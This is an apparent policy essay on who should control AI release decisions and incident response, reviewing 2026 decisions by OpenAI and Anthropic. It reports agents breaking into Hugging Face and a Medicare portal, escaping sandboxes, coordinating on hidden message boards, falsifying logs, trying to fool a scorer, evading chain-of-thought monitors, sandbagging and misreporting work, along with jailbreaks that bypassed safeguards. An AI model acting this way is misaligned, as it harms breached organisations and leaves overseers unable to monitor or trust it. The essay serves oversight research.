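This is a good way to test whether someone deserves a power, because two parties did the same job and the agency could compare their results over the same period. An AI regulator would have fewer results to compare. Boeing builds dozens of aircraft a month, whereas a developer that finished a new model every six weeks would produce five or six in eight months. The FAA also started with an easier decision. Airways points out that the returned power covers individual aircraft and not design certification, the stage at which the MCAS review had failed.

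### A schedule for one developer

The following hypothetical schedule shows how the parts of a handover could fit together. On 1 January 2027, a developer and an outside reviewer sign a contract that covers the developer's release decisions. A three-person panel settles disputes, and neither side can appoint or dismiss panel members alone.

| Stage | Power that moves to the reviewer | Condition for moving on | Condition for moving back one stage | Next stage begins, unless someone shows cause, on |
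|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish | Read internal records and publish findings without approval | The reviewer has finished two reviews before the releases they concerned | Not applicable; the panel can replace a reviewer that leaks secrets | 1 July 2027 |
| 2. Delay | Hold a release for 14 days | The reviewer has used or rehearsed the delay and given written reasons on time | The panel finds two delays groundless within a year | 1 January 2028 |
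| 3. Block, with override | Hold a release until the board publishes an override with a director's name and reasons | The panel checks a sample of approvals and blocks and finds them sound | The panel finds two blocks groundless within a year | 1 January 2029 |
| 4. Block, without override | Hold a release until the reviewer or the panel lifts the block | No further stage | The reviewer misses two deadlines within a year | Not applicable; the panel reviews the arrangement each year |

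Suppose the developer plans to release a model on 1 March, and the reviewer thinks its safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. In stage 1, the reviewer can publish that opinion, but the developer still releases the model on 1 March. In stage 2, the reviewer can delay the release until 15 March. In stage 3, the developer can't release the model unless a director signs an override, and in stage 4 the developer has to fix the safeguards or persuade the panel.

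At every stage, the developer can shut down a model in an emergency. The harm the reviewer can do by mistake grows with its power. A groundless delay in stage 2 sets the developer back two weeks. If the reviewer blocks the developer without good reason in stage 4, the block lasts until the panel overturns it.

If a law later gave the reviewer's stage 4 powers to a public authority, the authority would have the final say and could delegate routine decisions back to the developer, such as those about small updates to a model the authority had already approved.

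### Whether developers could keep the conditions unmet forever

A developer controls much of what the reviewer needs to meet the conditions. It could deliver its records late before every release, then cite the unfinished reviews as proof that the reviewer wasn't ready. It could hire away the reviewer's best people. It could also argue that the science of testing is immature, and it might be right. Anthropic's tiers of access and Demis Hassabis's plan for compulsory testing are open to the same tactics because neither sets a date for the next stage.

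The schedule sets dates to prevent this. On 1 July 2027, the reviewer gets the power to delay releases unless the developer convinces the panel that the reviewer has failed a condition through its own fault. A review that ran late because the developer withheld records would not count as such a failure. If the panel agrees with the developer, it can postpone the transfer by three months, at most twice per stage. If the panel doesn't rule in time, the transfer goes ahead. A developer that won every possible postponement would delay the start of stage 4 from 1 January 2029 to 1 July 2030.

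A fixed date creates the opposite danger, that an incompetent reviewer gains power because the postponements have run out. The panel can correct individual mistakes and send the reviewer back a stage, but only if its own members can judge the evidence. If nobody in 2030 can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer will bear the consequences of that uncertainty under this schedule instead of the public. That is defensible where the harm would be irreversible, but much harder to defend for ordinary faults that a company can fix after release.

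The schedule also does not prevent a developer from leaving the contract on 30 June 2027, the day before it would lose any control over timing. A notice period would help. If leaving took twelve months and the reviewer kept its powers and timetable during that period, the developer could not escape a particular stop by quitting. It could still break the contract, and a court might only make it pay damages, which a company with billions at stake might accept. The schedule therefore needs to be backed either by law or by a supplier, such as a cloud provider, that would refuse to serve a developer that abandoned the contract.

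Delegation has the reverse problem, because a cautious authority may never hand over its powers. Boeing waited about seven years to regain full power over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. But returning powers to the developer automatically on a set date would be a mistake, because the developer profits from a release and would get the decision even if an understaffed agency had failed to check whether it deserved it. Boeing's share of the MAX work grew from 28 tasks to 79, which is a good reason to make an authority decide each such transfer on the evidence.

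## How developers have used their power over releases

Anyone who leaves a release decision with a developer, or plans to hand one back, is trusting the company to stop when it should. The public decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 give some idea of how far that trust is justified.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot adequately safeguard, and says it acted on that promise when it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

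Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, is less confident. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters in September (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Hatheway argues that self-regulation has failed whenever commercial incentives and public safety diverged, so she doubts that a developer will stop when stopping is expensive. Chan's concern is that outsiders might not find out if it didn't.

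### Nine decisions and who made them

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What was known | Who decided | What outsiders had seen | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Drop the unconditional pledge to pause | Rivals might not pause | Anthropic | The old and new policies | A pause now depends partly on Anthropic's lead |
| April | Restrict Claude Mythos Preview | It had found thousands of serious software flaws | Anthropic | The UK's AI Security Institute and selected companies got access | A safeguarded model, Fable 5, followed in June |
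| April | Release GPT-5.5 | The institute had broken an earlier version of its safeguards | OpenAI | The model, but not a proper test of the final safeguards | Public release |
| 12 June | Take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Amazon researchers had got round a safeguard | Commerce Department | Government and private testers had attacked the safeguards before launch | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| July–August | Pause some training | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI | The break-in | The largest run began again on 28 August |
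| August–September | Delay GPT-6 Astra, then release it with limits | It had Critical cyber abilities and was harder to monitor | OpenAI | The institute and Apollo Research evaluated it | Release on 3 September |
| September | Pause training again | A research model had reached the internet | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer | Training resumed on 1 October |
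| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | It did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | OpenAI | No outside test reported | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | It left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Four assessors had signed agreements the day before | Public release |

The developer made eight of these nine decisions, and a government made the other. All nine concern OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about Google, xAI or Meta, although Meta also delayed its Muse model.

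### Two similar models in April

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, though Transformer judged it only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out an attack. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

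OpenAI relied on safeguards that made GPT-5.5 refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but it launched the model before the institute could verify the final version.

The fix may well have worked. Transformer did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and noted that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. But the launch counts against OpenAI's judgement, because the company went ahead without evidence that it might have been able to gather quickly. If six hours were enough to break the earlier safeguards, a useful retest might have taken only days.

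Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the strongest example in favor of trusting developers, because Anthropic gave up a general launch weeks before the first reports that the White House was considering reviews of new models. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, suggested a less flattering motive when he called fear-based marketing an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few "trustworthy people". The restriction may have been the right decision even if it was also good marketing.

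Restricting Mythos also let Anthropic decide who could first use it to find flaws in their own software, a power few people had discussed. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage because, apart from the British institute, only American organisations had access. The US cybersecurity agency reportedly had no access either. No public body had approved Anthropic's list, though the company may have had good reasons for it. Transformer also cited a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect such a model.

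### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its rivals were doing. The version that took effect on 24 February removed that commitment, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

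Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. Mark Zuckerberg defends fast releases for a similar reason, though he worries about falling behind China.

The argument is reasonable for a single company but works badly as a rule for all of them. If three developers are level and all follow it, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe their models are dangerous. Under the rule, each company also has to judge how far ahead it is, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

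Anthropic can fairly reply that it changed the promise openly. Keeping a pledge that a company expects to break in a crisis would mislead people more. But the change still weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic removed this one just as its models were becoming more dangerous, less than three months before Mythos Preview appeared.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's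 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the export order that took both models offline three days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The suspension is therefore not an example of a developer deciding to stop.

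Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of something other available models could already do. But the results come from the company the order restricted, and the government has not published its own account.

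The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The department approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later.

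Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a technique on four points:

- how much ability it gives the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

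Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A government using the same scale might still have acted, but it would have had to say which score concerned it.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

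OpenAI also paused only days after Anthropic, its main rival, had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can withstand a short pause that its rivals don't join, which is some evidence against Anthropic's reason for changing its pledge. But two weeks is a small test, and a six-month pause would hurt a developer far more.

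In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That pause is over. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that isn't a slip, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before it paused.)

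OpenAI itself decided to restart, based on its own tests. It had teams of AI agents attack its research environment, and some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws the agents had used and cut off internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no easy way for an agent to get out while hiding its activity from the company's monitors.

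These tests were serious, and OpenAI was frank about the results. But the public learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The Astra models

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a published threshold can influence a release. When early results suggested that the model might have Critical cyber abilities, the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of tests, up from 59% for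 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards for the rest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so outsiders had seen more of this model than of most models.

OpenAI released Astra knowing that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

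OpenAI says in its defence that these results came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade the monitors. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding its reasons.

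On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in testing, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone beyond the tasks that users had authorised. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. This left OpenAI with one less product to show there, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have released the model.

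Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. Jain had cited how GPT-6.1 reported its work to users as one reason for shelving it.

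The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and still slightly less honest than GPT-6. But press accounts of the shelving did not name the two safety tests that GPT-6.1 did worse on, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or OpenAI had changed it.

GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI has shelved a model that failed its tests, but has twice released one that made the tests less reliable. Less reliable tests may be the bigger problem, because a developer that can no longer detect a fault won't know to stop.

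### Whether the stops came before outside pressure

A stop is better evidence of a developer's own caution if nobody was pushing for it.

| Stop | Outside pressure beforehand | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted | None publicly known | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 offline | A government order | 19 days |
| Summer training pause | Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
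| GPT-6 Astra delayed | Scrutiny after the break-in, though OpenAI's own tests found the danger | Several weeks |
| September training pause | Public calls for a slowdown, which Altman had endorsed | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The same calls, and reports of further incidents | Seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 |

Only the Mythos restriction clearly came before outside pressure. All of OpenAI's stops followed the Hugging Face break-in, when journalists and officials were watching the company closely. But OpenAI also learned something new about its models from the break-in, so the timing alone doesn't show that pressure caused the stops. Anthropic faced similar questions in August, after its models had broken into three companies during tests, yet it still insisted publicly that it didn't need to slow down. Pressure can't fully explain the stops if two companies facing it took such different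 positions.

The stops were also short. The longest kept a model of its kind from the general public for about two months, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 before the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face attack. That is the only model OpenAI is known to have given up for safety reasons without a named successor. The record gives some reason to expect a developer to accept a delay of several weeks. But it contains no case in which a developer stopped despite facing the loss of its market position, which is the situation Anthropic's revised pledge addresses.

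### Why the visible record is a biased sample

A developer has good reason to announce that it stopped for safety, but much less reason to announce that it considered stopping and went ahead. The public usually learns of an unsafe decision to continue only if something goes wrong and somebody notices.

Judging a developer only by the decisions that become public can be misleading, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in one year a developer faces 20 decisions in which it ought to stop. It stops in eight of them and announces six. It goes ahead in the other 12, and the public finds out about two. Outsiders see six good decisions and two bad ones, so the developer appears to be right 75% of the time, when it was actually right 40% of the time.

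The most important hidden decisions probably concern models that the public never uses. Chan said that developers often run these without the safeguards that released models have. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they broke into the three companies. Someone at each company had either accepted this or failed to consider it, and outsiders learned of it only after the damage. OpenAI later reviewed its agents' activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions.

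The bias can also work against developers, because a break-in gets far more attention than a release delayed by a month. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for two delays, and the public doesn't know which models they affected. Some cautious decisions must therefore be missing from the table too, though a company that wants credit for them can publish them at any time.

To correct the bias, outsiders would need a list of all the decisions a developer made, including those to go ahead, with the evidence it had at the time, rather than more announcements of the same kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each important decision before acting on it. These records would provide such a list if someone outside the company could check that nothing was missing.

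## Who should decide after an incident

When a model breaks into someone else's computers, somebody has to contain it, notify the people affected, investigate what went wrong and decide when work can restart. In 2026 developers controlled nearly all of these steps. Only containment clearly depends on the speed and access that come from running the model. The other three depend mostly on information, which a developer can hand over.

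### How OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that in May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another through a shared software service, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers didn't understand the wider significance until an audit in July.

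On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the agents' message board. On-call staff advised that the test could keep running. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and on 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The leaders of incident response still didn't realise that the agents had been coordinating.

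OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July another alarm drew attention to the agents, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It told Hugging Face the same day and published a first account (OpenAI, 2026) on 21 July. OpenAI's full report and the joint report by METR and Redwood Research both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI resumed its largest training run two days later.

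Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on the alarms that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The restart on 7 July was probably a worse mistake than any missed alarm. OpenAI already knew that agents had seized an internal system, and two days later it restarted similar agents even though its leaders didn't understand what the first ones had been doing. OpenAI can fairly answer that the agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

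### Containment

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Hugging Face had meanwhile contained the attack on its own systems, so parties other than the developer may also need to act within minutes.

An outsider could share the developer's power to stop a model, and use it when staff see a problem and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. But the outsider would have to hear about the problem, and OpenAI told nobody outside the company in June.

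A developer can also believe it has stopped a model when it hasn't. On 23 July OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model behind most of the attack and closely related models. Six days later the company found another version from the same family still running. An outsider could check afterwards that everything is off, without having to carry out the shutdown itself.

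OpenAI has since introduced its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, and it is building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm. Both changes strengthen containment, but neither gives any authority to people outside the company.

### How long victims waited

Before a victim hears about a breach, the developer has to discover what its model did and then tell someone. Stricter reporting rules shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure.

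OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows both delays. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had accessed material including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that it found no evidence the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

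OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

| Case | Breach | Developer discovered it | First notice | Breach to discovery | Discovery to notice |
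|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | Agency emailed on 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Months earlier | After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Public told on 30 July | Months | At most 9 days |

Anthropic found its cases by scanning about 141,000 records of its own tests. It first identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, and later a fourth.

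Both companies went looking because of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim was the first to disclose. That is a good reason to report incidents to somebody who can warn other developers. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly, also finds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

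Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is true of Anthropic's cases, which nobody had noticed at the time. It is less true of the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might well have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. The Medicare breach fits Freedman and Hadfield's argument much better, because Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI's email.

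The Australian government was slow too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that Services Australia first read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public heard on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". Emails released later show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Governments also have reasons to control the timing of bad news, so a single agency should not decide when the public finds out.

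### What the reporting rules would have required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

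- theft of or tampering with a model's files that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

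New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, spells out how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These limits run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It then has 60 days after resolving the incident to submit a final report.

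Suppose all three sets of rules had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | How late the email of 10 September would have been | Why the rule probably didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | 14 days | Nobody died or was hurt, and the agent evaded an Australian website's controls rather than OpenAI's |
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 days | Not yet in force, and its definitions are similarly narrow |
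| EU code of practice | 17 August | 24 days | The breach was in Australia, involved an internal agent and had minor effects |

OpenAI probably broke none of these rules, though it would have missed every deadline if they had applied. The reports would have gone to officials in California, New York and Brussels, and none of the reporting provisions requires a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. Services Australia needed the warning most, because only it could fix the security flaw in its website.

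All three rules also start the clock too late to deal with the first delay. A developer that doesn't check its records can go for months without discovering anything and still report on time. It would be more sensible to require developers to search the records of agents with internet access at fixed intervals. Starting the clock at the breach would be unfair, since nobody can report what they don't know. A monthly search would have given OpenAI a chance to find the Medicare breach by mid-July.

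A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if nobody was hurt, and would require the developer to tell the victim within a few days through a channel that somebody watches. The developer would still write the first notice, because it knows what happened, but it wouldn't decide whether to send one. The main drawback would be the work of handling many trivial reports, which a short form for minor cases could reduce.

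California's law would have been harder to apply to the Hugging Face breach. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. That looks like deceiving the developer, but lawyers could argue over whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public about the breach the day after it recognised its role.

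### What METR and Redwood could investigate

A developer investigating its own accident has the best access to the evidence, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. It may be honest about what a model did while making much less effort to find out which manager let it happen.

In July, OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Three outside researchers, two from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the attack and read the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). This matters for prevention because hiding the answers wouldn't stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

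OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start date as 26 June, but almost all the records the researchers reviewed were from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope. The researchers therefore explained a lot about the agents but very little about why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June or restarted it in July.

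METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of serious cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower report first.

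That list still focuses on the model. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's finding that the breach exposed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". People designed and ran these safeguards, so an investigator also needs the company's internal messages and the right to question managers.

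### Sending in investigators

In his essay *Send them in*, Leicht proposes that the government send private evaluators into developers, and that investigating incidents be among their first jobs. They would report on what happened and what the company should do differently. He would prefer a law but doubts Congress will pass one soon, so he suggests the White House start by calling a company and asking it to admit a team.

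Leicht prefers private investigators to officials, partly because they already know how the labs work and safety staff talk to them more freely than they would to someone from the NSA. Federal departments are also competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built in one of them could be wasted if another wins. A private team can work for whichever department ends up in charge. He also dislikes placing officials inside private companies, as China does, and thinks independent evaluators would keep some distance between the state and the labs.

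Evaluators who have worked closely with a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. Leicht expects this to become less of a problem once the government requires access, because the company could no longer shut out a critical team. He admits that friendship and shared habits would remain, and suggests rotating the evaluators.

His plan is attractive because it could work within days. But the administration would decide whether to make the call, so it might investigate a company it dislikes and leave a political ally alone. Nobody would have a right to see the findings, either. A fixed trigger, such as any break-in to another organisation's system, and a deadline for publishing the findings would remove much of the administration's discretion.

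The investigators may also share the blame for an incident. Freedman and Hadfield trace Anthropic's breaches to a contractor that accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Meta has likewise described a misconfiguration by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models. An evaluator that set up a faulty test shouldn't investigate the incident, even if it knows the system better than anyone else. In a field of a few dozen organisations, this rule could exclude some of the best candidates.

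### A model from air accidents

METR's report also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A commenter there wanted a neutral investigator to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents.

The NTSB can investigate without being invited and can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its findings. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts because they know the equipment, but the NTSB keeps them out of the analysis. It usually issues a preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to finish the final one. Its conclusions about the cause of an accident are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and their staff to be frank. Victims can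 still sue and use the underlying facts.

The power to ground an aircraft or enforce the NTSB's recommendations belongs to the FAA, not the NTSB. This separation is useful because regulators also make mistakes. Part of the problem in the 737 MAX crashes was the FAA's supervision of Boeing, so an FAA investigation would have had to judge the FAA itself.

A body that investigates AI incidents could have the same access, publish its findings and be separate from the regulator. But it would have to work faster, because after a year several newer models would have replaced the one that caused the accident. The evidence is also easier to lose than wreckage, because a developer may delete logs or retrain the model. The first duty after a serious incident should therefore be to preserve the records and a secure copy of the model. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack,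 but it did so voluntarily.

The UN panel's brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but doesn't recommend any. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that such practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

### Who should permit a restart

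After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA, not Boeing, decided to ground the aircraft in March 2019 and to let it fly again in November 2020. At an AI developer, the people who decide whether to resume work after an incident are usually those who want it to continue. In its August report, OpenAI listed "approving restoration" among the decisions for which it still had to clarify who inside the company was responsible.

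The case for outside permission is stronger after an accident than for an ordinary release. The developer's judgement or controls have just failed, and the system is already off, so waiting won't leave a dangerous model running. The reviewer also has a narrower decision to make, because it only has to judge whether the developer has understood and fixed this failure, not whether the model is safe in general.

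METR and Redwood couldn't answer that question before OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August. Their investigation of the attack didn't cover the planned fixes, and they hadn't verified the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring system. In September another research model reached the internet, though it may not have been part of the restarted run.

Before signing, a reviewer could ask for an explanation of the cause, a test of the repair by someone who didn't build it, evidence that monitoring would now catch the same behaviour, and confirmation that the developer has told every victim it knows of. Permission could cover only the model and type of work involved, as OpenAI itself restarts work one task at a time. The reviewer might have ten working days to decide, with one extension if it publishes its reasons.

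If this rule had existed on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared service, the tests would probably have stayed off past 7 July. The delay alone would have achieved little, because the unknown flaw would have remained. But a reviewer who asked what the agents had been doing could have learned about the message board from the staff who had seen it in June. The reviewer might then have insisted on separating the agents properly before they went back to work, or might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's leaders did.

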